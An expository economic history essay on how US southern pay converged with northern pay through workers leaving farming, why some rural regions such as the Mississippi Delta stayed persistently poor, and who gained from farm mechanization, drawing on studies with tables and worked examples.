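The farm figures before 1940 are rough. They come from a series that includes everything self-employed farmers earned, not only the return on their labour, so Caselli and Coleman cut them to 58% of their original level. From 1940 the figures cover only the wages of people who were employed and had worked at least 50 weeks in the previous year. They leave out the profits of self-employed farmers, along with most seasonal pickers and anyone who had lost their job.

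### Three ways for southern pay to catch up

Average pay in a region depends on how many of its workers farm and on what farm and other jobs pay:

average pay = farm share × farm pay + (1 − farm share) × non-farm pay

Southern pay could therefore approach northern pay in three ways. Southerners could leave farming faster than northerners. Farm pay could rise towards non-farm pay throughout the country, which would help the South more because a larger share of its workers farmed. Or southerners' pay could catch up with that of northerners in the same sector.

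The next table shows an illustrative case. At the start, 20% of northerners and 60% of southerners farm. Northern jobs pay $1,000 a year outside farming and $500 in farming, and southern jobs pay 20% less in both sectors. The farm share then falls to 10% in the North and 20% in the South. Next, farm pay rises from half of non-farm pay to three quarters. Finally, southern pay in each sector rises from 80% to 90% of the northern level.

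| | Northern average | Southern average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $900 | $560 | $340 |
| After workers leave farming | $950 | $720 | $230 |
| After farm pay rises everywhere | $975 | $760 | $215 |
| After southern pay rises within each sector | $975 | $855 | $120 |

In the first step, average southern pay rises by $160 although no job pays more than before. Workers who find other jobs double their pay, while those who stay on southern farms still earn $400. The average can rise even when nobody gains. If a third of the southern farm workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures, average pay would have risen from $560 to $600.

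The order of the steps affects the result. If farm pay had risen before anyone changed jobs, it would have narrowed the gap by $70 instead of $15, because more southerners would still have been farming. Caselli and Coleman avoid this problem by using averages of the values at the start and end of each period:

effect of changing sector = (southern farm shortfall × fall in southern farm share) − (northern farm shortfall × fall in northern farm share)

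effect of rising farm pay = fall in national farm shortfall × (southern farm share − northern farm share)

The farm shortfall is how far farm pay falls below non-farm pay, as a share of the national average pay for all workers. The first two channels together are the contribution of structural transformation to convergence. Any remaining convergence comes from southern pay catching up within sectors.

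Caselli and Coleman attribute 81% of the convergence between 1880 and 1950, and 58% of that between 1940 and 1990, to structural transformation. Kim and Lee found almost the same result for the later period, then analysed Black and white workers separately. The table gives Caselli and Coleman's figures for 1880–1950 and Kim and Lee's for the rest, in percentage points of average pay. A minus sign means the gap widened.

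| | Total narrowing | Workers changing sector | Farm pay rising everywhere | Southern pay catching up within sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, 1880–1950 | 44.0 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| All workers, 1940–90 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| White workers, 1940–90 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Black workers, 1940–90 | 59.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 42.2 |
| All workers, 1990–2020 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
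| White workers, 1990–2020 | −5.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −5.2 |
| Black workers, 1990–2020 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

Between 1940 and 1990, structural transformation accounted for 93% of the convergence among white workers but only 30% among Black workers. This does not mean that it did less for Black workers. It narrowed their regional gap by about 18 points, compared with 16 for white workers. The percentages differ because Black workers in the South also gained another 42 points on Black workers in the North within the same sector. (These figures compare Black workers in two regions, so they do not measure the gap between Black and white pay.)

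Kim and Lee's explanation is that discrimination in hiring and schooling had been worse in the South and declined faster there, especially after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The timing fits, but they did not measure discrimination directly. Because they divide the economy into only two sectors, the gain within the non-farm sector also includes moves from domestic service to factories and any effect of minimum-wage law. Discrimination had also kept some Black workers on farms, so its decline could have contributed to the other two channels.

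Black migration to the North could have narrowed the gap without raising southern pay. An earlier version of the study, *Racial Heterogeneity in the U.S. Structural Transformation and Regional Convergence* (Kim and Lee, 2023), cites Leah Boustan's estimate that Black wages in the North would have been 7% higher in 1970 if no migrants had arrived after 1940. But when Kim and Lee excluded southern-born Black workers in the North, the share due to structural transformation fell further, from 30% to 21%.

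Workers leaving farming had raised the South's average pay, but after 1990 this could add little more, since farming employed only about 2% of American workers. The regional pay gap among white workers then widened because southern pay fell behind in the non-farm sector.

### Why farm pay rose as farm jobs disappeared

Caselli and Coleman attribute the rise in relative farm pay to the falling cost of learning non-farm skills. In their model, each person decides once, at the start of working life, whether to farm straight away or to train for other work. Some people need more training than others. In a simplified version without interest, training is worthwhile if

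non-farm pay × (working years − training years) > farm pay × working years

Someone with 40 working years who could earn $500 a year on a farm or $1,000 elsewhere would gain from training that took less than 20 years. If farm pay were $750, the training would have to take less than 10 years to be worthwhile.

Suppose better schools halve the training everyone needs for nonfarm work. More young people then choose other work, farmers have fewer workers to hire, and farm pay rises until no one else wants to leave. So farm employment can fall while farm pay rises.

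Schooling became easier for rural children to get. The number of single-teacher public schools fell from 200,000 in 1916 to 1,800 in 1970, as buses took children to larger schools. People also lived longer, which gave them more years to benefit from their training. The link between schooling and leaving farm work is plausible. In 1940, only two of 119 industries had workers with less schooling than those in agriculture. An Arkansas planter complained in 1900 that young people who learned to read, write and do sums wanted to go to town.

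Caselli and Coleman's simulations also match regional pay and farm prices better when training costs fall. With constant costs, southern pay reached only 56% of northern pay in 1980, and farm prices fell by 84% relative to other prices. With falling costs, southern pay reached 97%, somewhat above the actual 90%, and relative farm prices changed little, as in reality. Only the simulation with falling costs had people moving from the South to the North rather than the reverse.

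In Caselli and Coleman's model, the typical person in 1880 would have needed 15 years of training, starting at age ten, to qualify for non-farm work, compared with just under one year in 1980. No ordinary factory job required 15 years of preparation, so this training time must include other obstacles, such as living far from jobs or facing employers who refused to hire Black workers. Caselli and Coleman suggest that it could also include a dislike of unhealthy towns. Their results are good evidence that leaving farming became easier, but weaker evidence that schools were the main reason.

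The argument also depends on farm pay having risen relative to other pay. The standard *Historical Statistics of the United States* shows almost no such rise, but Caselli and Coleman found a mistake in its count of farm workers for 1900. When they corrected the mistake and used revised data, they found a clear rise, though smaller than in their own series.

Year-to-year changes in pay support the idea that departures made farm labour scarcer. *Leaving the Farm to Go to the City* (Williamson, 1990) covers eight countries between the 1860s and the 1960s. In all but New Zealand, farm pay rose more after a year in which city pay had been far ahead, presumably because people had left. The response was weaker in the United States than in Germany, Sweden or Denmark, so pay did not necessarily adjust quickly even where people had a reputation for moving readily.

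### What the farm pay gap measures

In Michigan in the 1890s, farm wages were about half of what unskilled city workers earned, but this gap overstated how much a farm worker could gain by moving to a city. Rent and food cost more there, and many farmers provided hired hands with meals or lodging on top of their wages. After adjusting for living costs, payments in kind, unemployment and workers' ages, Hatton and Williamson (1991), in *Wage gaps between farm and city*, found that the real difference was 9 to 13%.

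Whether farm wages caught up also depends on who farm workers are compared with. *What Explains Wage Gaps Between Farm and City?* (Hatton and Williamson, 1989) compared them nationally with unskilled city workers and adjusted for living costs, which were 30% higher in cities in 1941. By this measure, farm pay fell from almost 70% of city pay before the First World War to a little over 60% in the 1920s and about 45% in the late 1930s. Caselli and Coleman's figures rise slightly between 1920 and 1940, but they use different data and compare farm workers with all other workers, including clerks and professionals. Farm workers may have kept pace with the average American worker while falling behind unskilled city workers, whose jobs they could most easily have taken.

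Some of the national wage gap existed because so many farm workers lived in the low-paid South. Alston and Hatton (1991), in *The Earnings Gap Between Agricultural and Manufacturing Laborers, 1925-1941*, counted payments in kind and compared labourers within the same region. They found that farm and factory workers earned similar amounts before the Depression, but that a large gap opened in the early 1930s. *The Farm-Nonfarm Wage Gap in the Antebellum United States* found that the gap before the Civil War was also small within local labour markets but larger for the country as a whole. A southern farm worker in the 1920s therefore probably had more to gain from leaving the region than from taking a labouring job nearby.

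High unemployment can sustain a gap even when people are free to move. A worker choosing between farm and city has to consider the chance of finding a job:

expected city pay = city pay × (1 − unemployment rate)

If a city job pays $20 a week and a quarter of the city's workers are unemployed, the expected pay is $15, so a secure farm job at $15 is just as attractive. When Hatton and Williamson made this adjustment for 1890 to 1941, it explained some of the gap between city and farm wages, but much of it remained, and the remainder grew during the 1920s and 1930s. Williamson points to slumps, in which factories cut jobs more readily than wages, while farm pay fell as people stayed on farms or returned to them. Unemployment in the cities therefore lowered the pay even of farm workers who had never worked there. Lower crop prices accounted for about a quarter of the gap's increase between the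 wars.

People who stay in farming may also have different skills from those who leave. Caselli and Coleman found that the gap between farm and non-farm pay, measured as a percentage of average pay, shrank by 34 points between 1940 and 1990. Among workers of the same age, sex, race and schooling, it shrank by 27 points, so changes in these characteristics explain only about a fifth of the narrowing.

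Measured schooling may miss differences in ability. *Wages, Human Capital, and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf and Schoellman, 2017) examined this for American employees between 1980 and 2015. Non-farm workers earned about 50% more an hour than farm workers and had two and a half more years of schooling. An extra year of schooling was associated with a larger rise in pay in services than in farming. Schooling would explain only part of the gap if each year were worth the same to everyone, but allowing for the difference in returns reduced the unexplained gap to 6%.

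Herrendorf and Schoellman think this is mostly because people who learn more from each year of school choose non-farm work. If so, a typical farm worker who changed sector would gain much less than the difference in average pay between the sectors, so they looked at the pay of people who had switched within the past year. The gaps below are adjusted for sex and state, and the gains are relative to workers who stayed in farming.

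| New sector | Average pay advantage over farming (%) | Gain for people who left farming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 67 | 11 |
| Less skilled services | 35 | 5 |
| Skilled services | 81 | 11 |

The average farm worker might gain even less than this, since people who expect to benefit most are the most likely to switch. But the survey loses track of anyone who changes address, so it may miss some of the largest gains, those from moving to a better-paid area. A second survey that follows people when they move gave similar results, but it contained few farm workers. Neither analysis includes self-employed farmers, who are about half of the agricultural workforce. The published version, *Wages, Human Capital, and Barriers to Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf and Schoellman, 2018), concludes that barriers to leaving farming are considerably smaller than earlier research had claimed.

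That conclusion is more convincing for the United States after 1980 than for the decades when most people left the land. By 1980 farming employed only 3% of workers, and those who remained were probably less representative of the population than farm workers had been in 1940. *Urban‐Industrial Development and Income Differentials between Occupations* compared the incomes of farmers and factory operatives in the 1960 census, and considered the gap too large for a labour market in balance. The gap was no wider in counties further from cities, so distance alone does not explain it. Black men who went north also nearly doubled their earnings, far more than the 5 to 11% that farm workers gained after 1980.

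Poverty may have stopped some people from moving. Chicago Policy Review's *Down on the Farm* describes research in which rural Bangladeshis who received an incentive to move to a city tended to do better. A southern sharecropper in 1940, with no savings and little schooling, was in some ways more like them than like an American farm employee in 2000. Differences in skill probably explain most of the recent American gap, but they are a poor explanation for the whole gap in the South before the 1960s.

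### How many working lives did it take?

Southern pay took a century to rise from 41% to 90% of northern pay. The gap narrowed quickly between 1900 and 1920, in the 1940s and in the 1970s, but widened in the 1920s. A southerner who started work in 1920 would have seen average pay in the region rise only from 59% to 60% of the northern level by 1940, while someone who started in 1940 would have seen it reach 90% before retiring. These are regional averages, and some farming counties did not catch up at all.

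Farm workers waited even longer for the pay gap to narrow. A person who began farm work at 18 in 1900 was 58 in 1940, when farm pay was still only 35% of non-farm pay. By the time it reached 69% in 1980, most of the people who had worked for the lower pay had left farming, retired or died.

Farm pay has not caught up. Farmworkers earned an average of $18.12 an hour in 2024, 60% of the $30.13 earned by nonfarm workers, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Real wages for U.S. nonsupervisory farm and nonfarm workers, 1990–2024*. Whether the gap is still narrowing depends on the data. Kim and Lee's census figures show relative farm pay falling from 71% in 2000 to 68% in 2020. But the Congressional Research Service's *Rising Agricultural Wages* reports that the hourly pay of field and livestock workers rose by 105% between 2005 and 2024, compared with 70% for wages and salaries across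 the private sector. Growers say workers have become harder to find. The USDA ended the survey behind these hourly farm wages in August 2025, according to Choices' *Potential Wage Bill Implications of the New AEWR Methodology for H-2A Workers*, so it will be harder to tell whether scarcity continues to raise farm pay.

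## Why did some farm regions stay poor?

Average pay in the South had reached 78% of the northern level by 1960, but many farming counties were far poorer than the region as a whole. In Tunica County, in the Mississippi Delta, eight in ten families had incomes below the poverty line at the 1960 census, according to Time's *A Nation Within a Nation*. In 1959 the poverty rate was 22% nationally but over 50% in much of the rural South and on Native American lands, according to the Housing Assistance Council's *Revisiting Poverty in Rural America*.

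### Rural poverty in 1967 and today

President Lyndon Johnson's National Advisory Commission on Rural Poverty, created in 1966, counted 14 million poor people in rural America in its report, *The People Left Behind* (1967). The commission added that the number would have been even larger if so many people had not moved to the city (quoted in Belden and George, 2014).

One rural resident in four was poor, compared with one in eight in metropolitan areas, according to the summary of the commission's findings in Gilmour's *Institutional Limitations and Opportunities to Alleviate Rural Poverty*. Most of the rural poor did not live on farms, and most were not Black. Adults on farms averaged 8.8 years of schooling, compared with 11.1 in urban areas. Rural unemployment approached 12% in the off-season, when the national rate was below 4%.

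Rural poverty fell sharply during the 1960s but has changed little since the mid-1970s, according to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Many Rural Americans Are Still "Left Behind"* (2020). By 2020 the rural rate was only 3 percentage points above the urban one, but the poorest counties were still in much the same places.

The USDA classes a county as persistently poor if its poverty rate has been at least 20% for 30 years or more. *Persistent Poverty Counties* explains that, for the current list, a county must have reached 20% in the 1990 and 2000 censuses and in the 2007–11 and 2017–21 American Community Surveys. The list has 318 counties, about a tenth of all US counties, down from 353 a decade earlier, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Number of counties in persistent poverty falls from a decade ago*. Thirty-six counties joined the list and 70 left it. Most of those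 that left were in the Southern Coastal Plains, which include much of the Black Belt, a band of former plantation counties across the Deep South. The agency's *Poverty Area Measures* (2025) added newer poverty rates but did not extend the 30-year measure.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *341 U.S. Counties Experiencing Persistent Poverty* (2023) used a slightly different measure. More than 80% of the 341 counties, or at least 273, were in the South, according to Advocate Channel. Fifteen states had none. The southern counties held only 55% of the listed counties' population, so the others were much more populous on average. Farrigan (2021), in *Rural Poverty Has Distinct Regional and Racial Patterns*, counted 310 persistently poor counties, of which 267 were rural. The rural ones clustered in the Delta, Appalachia, the Black Belt, the southern border and Native American lands.

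The Congressional Research Service's *The 10-20-30 Provision* (2025) reports that researchers have found between 300 and 500 persistently poor counties, depending on the years and surveys they used. Rounding also affects the count, since a county with a poverty rate of 19.9% meets the 20% threshold only if researchers round to the nearest whole number. Some of the 70 counties that left the USDA list may therefore have changed very little. The classification matters to counties because since 2009 Congress has reserved part of the budget of several programmes, often 10%, for those that are persistently poor.

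### The Delta and the Midwest

Losses of farm jobs and people cannot alone explain why the Delta stayed poor, because the Midwest had both too. Midwestern farmers bought tractors long before most Delta planters did, and many of their counties have lost people for decades. Kansas and Illinois, whose rural areas rely on farming, were among the states with the largest rural population losses in the 2010s. Yet few of these Midwestern counties stayed poor. In 2015–19 the poverty rate in the non-metropolitan South was 19.7%, nearly 6 percentage points above the rate in southern cities and suburbs, but the USDA Economic Research Service found little such gap in the Midwest.

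One difference between the Delta and the Midwest was who owned the land. Most farmers on the Delta's plantations were sharecroppers. When a landowner bought machines, a sharecropper's family lost its income and usually its house, and had no land or equipment to sell. Most older farmers in the Midwest owned land, so a family that gave up farming could sell or rent its fields to a neighbour, whose larger farm then earned more.

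Schooling also differed. The Carsey Institute's *Education in Chronically Poor Rural Areas Lags Across Generations* reports that 45% of residents in chronically poor rural areas had no more than a high-school education, compared with 22 to 33% in other kinds of rural area. These other areas include declining places that depended on natural resources, the nearest match to shrinking Midwestern farm counties. Parents in those declining places had less schooling than parents in rural areas with attractive scenery, but their children got considerably more education than people in the chronically poor areas.

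Midwestern farm families had more industry nearby than Southern ones. The Midwest made many of the machines that replaced its farm workers. Deere, for example, was based in Moline, Illinois, and built tractors in Waterloo, Iowa. In the South, about 30% of workers were still in farming, forestry or fishing in 1940, compared with 12% elsewhere. New factories did not necessarily help the plantation counties. During the 1950s most new industrial jobs went to centres of at least 25,000 people, according to *Farm Fiasco* (1969), a law review article on rural poverty. The Delta had few towns that large.

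Race affected who could take the available jobs. Southern employers and schools discriminated against Black residents, and planters controlled much of local politics. Black people make up 27% of the population in rural counties with very low incomes but 1% in those with very high incomes, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Employment, Poverty, and Public Assistance in the Rural United States*. But race cannot be the whole explanation, because central Appalachia, which is mostly white, has also stayed poor.

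The two regions may also have lost different people. In the Midwest, men who were farming when tractors arrived were no more likely to move away than their neighbours, and many farm boys stayed to farm. Chapel and Hung (2024), in *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality*, linked census records from 1900 to 1940 to see which Black southerners left the region. Those who left were disproportionately aged 18 to 39, and they were about 6 percentage points more likely to be able to read and write than those who stayed. The gap was about 4 points among people from the same town or county. Those who left had worked in only slightly better-paid occupations, so the South lost some of its better-schooled young workers but not a wealthy elite.

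### How departures can keep a place poor

*Farm Fiasco* describes how the loss of young workers could discourage investment. People who left farming often looked first for other work nearby, and if enough of them gathered in one place, firms might move there to hire them cheaply. But young people increasingly left for distant cities, and where they did, the remaining workforce was too small and scattered to attract an employer.

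Local services then became harder to pay for. These communities raised about 70% of the money themselves. As Gilmour explains, a typical village had many older residents who needed services and few working adults to pay taxes or run the community. It needed decent schools and roads to attract a factory, but also needed the factory's taxes to pay for them. Federal aid did not always make up the difference. In 1966 the main federal programme for disadvantaged schoolchildren gave the richest tenth of rural counties twice as much money as the poorest tenth.

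Departures also change a county's poverty rate directly, even if the incomes of those who stay don't change. Suppose 3,000 of a county's 10,000 people are poor. If 2,000 people leave and only 300 of them are poor, the rate rises from 30% to 34%. If all 2,000 are poor, the rate falls to 12.5% and the county drops off the list.

Most people who left Delta plantations were poor, so their departure should have lowered the poverty rate there, but it remained high because many of those who stayed, and many of their children, still earned very little. The loss of young workers and tax revenue helps explain why they found it hard to recover, but Midwestern villages suffered similar losses without ending up as poor as the Delta. Such losses seem to do lasting harm mainly where residents start with little property or schooling.

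### Did scarce labour help the South?

Some economists think that migration helped the places people left, because scarce labour pushed up pay and encouraged investment. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang, 2024) tested this idea on 1,096 southern counties, using the migration of Black and white southerners between 1940 and 1970.

Counties that lost more of their people tended to have fewer factory jobs after 1970, about 0.9% fewer for each extra percentage point of out-migration. But people may have left because jobs were already scarce. Yang therefore reversed Derenoncourt's method, using earlier migrants' routes to isolate departures caused by opportunities elsewhere. Many Mississippians had followed the railway to Chicago, while many people from Louisiana had gone to Los Angeles. If Los Angeles later attracted more newcomers than Chicago, Louisiana counties would lose more people than Mississippi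 counties for reasons unrelated to their own economies.

Yang first predicted how many people would arrive in each county outside the South from conditions there, such as incomes, rents and housing. The next step was to assign those arrivals to southern counties using migration links from 1910 to 1940:

predicted out-migration rate = sum of (predicted arrivals in each northern county × its past migration link to the southern county) ÷ southern county's population in 1940

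Yang then compared counties in the same state that had similar crops, farm sizes, shares of sharecroppers and earlier migration. A typical difference in northern pull (one standard deviation) raised out-migration by 3.7% of a county's 1940 population. The table shows the average effect of that difference on a county's economy between 1970 and 2010, relative to 1940 and 1950.

| | Effect of stronger northern pull (%) | Clearly different from zero? |
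|---|---|---|
| Farm employment | −4.2 | borderline |
| Tractors | +15.0 | yes |
| Farm output | −3.3 | no |
| Factory employment | +8.2 | yes |
| Factory payroll | +15.4 | yes |
| Factory capital spending | +13.6 | no |
| Factory value added | +8.6 | no |
| Wholesale employment | +18.6 | yes |
| Retail employment | +7.5 | yes |
| Median years of schooling | −0.9 | yes |

Yang argues that farms can replace workers with machines more easily than factories can. When labour became scarce, farmers bought tractors, which freed still more workers, and local factories hired some of them. Factory payrolls grew faster than factory employment, so pay per worker probably rose. The evidence that factories invested more is weaker, because the estimate for capital spending is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Schooling did not improve, so any gains did not come from a better-educated workforce.

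These estimates compare counties, and a factory that opened in one county might otherwise have opened in a neighbouring one. The main estimates also hold a county's current population constant, so a shrinking county could have more factory jobs per resident without having more in total. And they are reliable only if ties to northern cities affected southern counties solely through people leaving, but those ties might also have brought in customers or money that migrants sent home.

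Yang estimated the effect of migration on the whole region by comparing a model of the economy with a version in which nobody could move from the South to the North. In the model, migration between 1940 and 1970 raised living standards by 3.2% in the South and lowered them by 0.4% in the North. Scarce labour may have helped the South, but in the model migration explains only about 7% of the fall in farming's share of southern employment by 2010.

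Chapel and Hung studied how the earlier migration, from 1910 to 1940, affected wages. They too used old migration routes to predict departures. Moving a county up one percentile in Black out-migration raised the average weekly wage of its remaining Black workers by 1.3% in 1940 and had no clear effect on white wages. In counties that lost more people, adults had no more schooling, but Black boys aged 14 to 16 were more likely to be in school. One possible reason is that relatives in the North sent money home.

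The direction of the wage effect is plausible, but its size is not. If the estimate were right, Black workers' wages would have been at least 65% higher in a county at the 75th percentile of out-migration than in one at the 25th. That is not far below the 80 to 100% that migrants gained by going north. Chapel and Hung also measured northern demand by the growth of each northern county's southern-born Black population, which would rise if floods or crop failures drove people out of the South. Yang reduced this problem by predicting arrivals from northern conditions. The wage figures also leave out sharecroppers.

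### Which places gained from departures?

Yang's account probably fits southern counties with towns and factories that could hire the workers farms no longer needed. Yang did not report results for these counties separately, but new industrial jobs were concentrated in larger towns, which supports this reading. Chapel and Hung's account fits cotton counties before 1940, when planters could not yet buy a mechanical picker and had to compete for the workers who remained. It is harder to apply to the 1950s, when growers could buy machines instead, so pay for picking cotton fell even as people left.

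The account of decline in *The People Left Behind* better fits the Delta, central Appalachia and the more isolated parts of the Black Belt. Yang's findings do not contradict this, because a Delta county could have gained factory jobs compared with similar counties and still have had more than 20% of its residents in poverty, especially if former sharecroppers did not get the new jobs. Neither account fits the farming counties of the Midwest well, since many of them lost people without becoming persistently poor.

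The disagreement affects what governments should do. Yang argues that the results support encouraging people to leave rural areas with too many workers. In 1967 Congress took the opposite view, declaring that such migration was often not in the interests of the poor and added to crowding in city slums. The commission wanted to attract industry to growing towns in poor rural districts instead. Paying people to move may achieve little, because studies summarised by the Institute for Research on Poverty indicate that few are likely to accept. Even if many left, the resulting shortage of workers would do little for residents too old to work.

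## Who gained from higher farm productivity?

Farm machinery made the United States more than 8% richer in 1954 than it would have been with horses, according to Steckel and White. Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up with such a gain after prices, wages and rents have adjusted. Competition between the farmers who bought tractors passed much of the benefit on to people who bought food.

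### What the 8% measures

The estimate uses the same imaginary farm sector as the earlier figure of 14.4 million workers, one that grows the crops of 1954 with the horses and methods of 1910. Steckel and White assumed that the 8.4 million extra farm workers would have come from factories and other goods-producing industries, where pay averaged $1.65 an hour. They used these workers' pay as the value of what the country would have lost.

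| Gain from farm machinery in 1954 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Work done elsewhere by people whom farms no longer needed | 27.8 |
| Exports of crops that horses would otherwise have eaten | 1.0 |
| Crops added to storage | 0.6 |
| Grazing on land not needed for horse feed | 0.2 |
| Less tractor fuel | −0.4 |
| Total | 29.2 |

The total was 8.0% of that year's national output, or 8.7% of the smaller output the economy would have produced if it had still relied on horses. Output per person had doubled since 1910, and machinery would account for about an eighth of that growth. For comparison, Steckel and White cite the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate that railways added only about 1% to American income in 1890. They explain that canals and rivers could carry freight almost as cheaply as trains, while horses were a poor substitute for tractors.

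Some of the assumptions make the gain look too large. Steckel and White assumed too long a working year for the extra farm workers, and correcting this lowers the gain to about 7.1% of output. If the extra workers would also have earned 30% less than the average in those industries, the gain falls to about 5%. Steckel and White also assumed that people would buy less food because of lower incomes, but not because of higher prices. Higher prices would probably have led Americans to eat less meat, which would have saved a lot of land and labour, since about four fifths of the corn crop went to animals.

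The cost of the machines matters less. Steckel and White deducted only fuel, because the inflation-adjusted value of machinery and work animals per acre was almost the same in 1954 as in 1910. Olmstead and Rhode estimated that farmers spent a total of $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955. Deducting that full amount instead of only fuel would still leave a gain of 7.5%.

Other omissions make the gain look too small. Tractors let farmers plant and harvest at the best time, which raised yields. If machinery caused a third of the increase in corn yields, as one estimate suggests, the gain rises to 8.5%. Steckel and White also put no value on how much easier tractors made the work.

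A gain of 5 to 9% seems reasonable. About 95% of the central estimate is the work of people who were no longer needed on farms, valued at $3,300 a year each, assuming they had other jobs. The estimate does not deduct what they lost while looking for those jobs or show who received the $29.2 billion.

### People who bought food

Because demand for food is inelastic, much of the saving from machinery went into lower prices. Steckel and White describe a long fall in the relative price of food, which left even poor families with more to spend on other things. They argue that without machinery and better yields, food prices would have kept rising as they had in the two decades before 1910.

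Food also took a smaller share of household budgets, falling from about 43% in 1901 to 30% in 1950 and 13% in 2002–03 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' spending surveys. Cheaper food explains only part of this drop, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same. With the income elasticity of 0.2 that Steckel and White use, a family whose income doubles buys only about 15% more food, so the share of its income spent on food would fall from 40%, for example, to 23%.

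Lower food prices helped poor families most in proportion to their budgets. A 10% fall in food prices saves 4% of total spending for a family that spends 40% of its budget on food, but only 1% for a family that spends 10%. But shop prices fall by a smaller percentage than farm prices. If farmers receive 40 cents of every dollar that shoppers spend on food, a 10% fall in farm prices can lower shop prices by at most 4%, and processors and shops may keep part of the saving.

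### Farmers on the treadmill

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared farming to a treadmill because farmers had to keep adopting new methods to keep their incomes from falling. The first to adopt a new method made a good profit. As others followed, output rose and prices fell, until the method brought no extra profit and farmers who had not adopted it were losing money.

In this hypothetical example, three farmers in a large market each grow 1,000 bushels at a cost of 90 cents a bushel, including normal pay for their own work. A new machine cuts the cost to 70 cents and raises output to 1,150 bushels. Each 1% increase in the market's total output lowers the price by about 2%.

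| | Price per bushel | First farmer's profit | Second farmer's profit | Third farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the machine | $1.00 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| The first farmer and a few others have it | $1.00 | $345 | $100 | $100 |
| Half of all farmers have it, including the second | $0.87 | $196 | $196 | −$30 |
| Almost everyone except the third farmer has it | $0.76 | $69 | $69 | −$140 |

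Food buyers pay 24% less. The first two farmers earn less profit than they did before the machine existed, even though each was right to buy it. The third could also buy one and earn $69, but a small farm might not produce enough to cover the cost. Otherwise the third farmer can accept less than normal pay for a while or sell the farm to one of the others.

Real farmers faced a less severe treadmill because population growth raised demand for food. From 1933, federal price supports also slowed the fall in prices. Some of the extra output went into government-financed storage instead of reaching shoppers, so taxpayers bore part of the cost of keeping farm incomes up.

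In *Mechanical Harvesting and the California Tomato Industry*, Brandt and French (1983) simulated the industry with and without the mechanical harvester and concluded that consumers gained the most from it in the long run. Their estimate for growers ranged from a loss of $62 million to a gain of $164 million, depending on how expensive labour would have been without the machine.

In 1987, Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, revised these figures to allow for the market power of canneries. A few canneries bought most of the crop. When a large buyer wants more tomatoes, it has to raise the price it pays for all of them, so it buys fewer and pays less than it would if it had many competitors. Kim and colleagues estimated the competitive price from the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which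 growers increase output when the price rises by 1%:

competitive price = actual price × (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity of supply)

Growers received $32.06 a ton in 1977. With an elasticity of 1.627, they would have received $51.76 in a competitive market. The table shows the resulting division of the gains from the harvester for 1960–77.

| | Gain if wage costs would have stayed at the level seen with the machine ($ millions) | Gain if they would have been twice as high ($ millions) |
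|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 297 | 733 |
| Growers | 70 | 197 |
| Canneries | 70 | 197 |

Consumers received about two thirds of the gain in both cases. The growers' gain is less certain because it depends on how much they would have supplied at prices far below any they had faced. Brandt and French found possible losses for growers because they made different assumptions about this. These figures leave out the displaced pickers.

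The growers' total combines very different results for individual growers. An early mechanical harvester could cover about 100 acres in a season, but 65% of California's growers had fewer than that in tomatoes in 1964. Growers in other states also lost market share, as California went from producing about half of the country's processing tomatoes in the early 1960s to more than 90% by 1980.

### Landowners and farm subsidies

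Anyone who owns land can benefit from higher farm profits without farming, because farmers will pay more to rent or buy it. If a gain is expected to last, its effect on the price of land is roughly:

rise in land price = extra yearly profit ÷ interest rate

At an interest rate of 5%, a farm that earns $100 a year after all other costs is worth $2,000. In the treadmill example, that profit eventually falls to $69, so the farm's value falls to $1,380. Better machinery can therefore make farmland cheaper when demand is inelastic. The tractor also increased the supply of usable land by freeing fields that had grown feed for horses.

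Suppose the government now pays the farm's owner $31 a year. The farm's price returns to $2,000, and the benefit goes to whoever owned the land when the government announced the payments. A later buyer receives the $31 a year but has paid $620 more for the land, so the subsidy leaves them no better off. A tenant may gain nothing if the landlord raises the rent by the same amount.

Land prices followed a similar path, though machinery was only one cause. In the Department of Agriculture's figures, an average acre of farmland cost about $69 in 1920, $32 in 1940 and $196 in 1970. The price fell after a wartime boom ended and then during the Depression. Between 1940 and 1970, it roughly doubled after adjusting for inflation, as population growth, price supports and demand from farmers who wanted more land for their machines pushed it up.

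The economist Barrett Kirwan estimated in 2009 that landlords captured about a quarter of each dollar of farm subsidy in the 1990s through higher rents, while tenants kept the rest. Those tenants had their own machinery and could bargain over a lease, which put them in a much stronger position than sharecroppers in the 1930s.

### Makers of machines and fuel

Farmers spent $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955: $0.7 billion on new machines after trade-ins, $1.1 billion on fuel and lubricants, and $0.4 billion on repairs. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that this was about 6% of everything farm families spent on production and living. Most of the money paid for steel, oil and labour, but even if all of it had been profit, it would have equalled less than 8% of the gain that Steckel and White estimated for 1954.

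By 1939, tractor makers employed more production workers than the rest of the farm-equipment industry combined. But they competed hard on price and features, so much of the benefit went to their customers. AI developers may keep a larger share of the benefit from AI if they face less competition.

The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, because farmers who had raised their own horses and feed now had to pay machinery and oil companies. Olmstead and Rhode think the association exaggerated the loss of independence, since many farmers had already been buying animals and feed, and tractors made farmers less dependent on hired help. The change was worse for people who bred horses or sold hay and oats, because part of the money farmers spent on tractors had previously gone to them.

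### Why the tomato pickers received no compensation

Workers also gained from cheaper food, but those who lost their jobs saved much less on food than they lost in wages. The tomato harvester was unusual because economists asked at the time whether its gains were large enough to make up for these losses. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that the gross social return on the money spent developing the harvester was about 1,000%. They found that the return would still have been highly favourable if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. Nobody compensated the pickers, who had no organisation to demand it.

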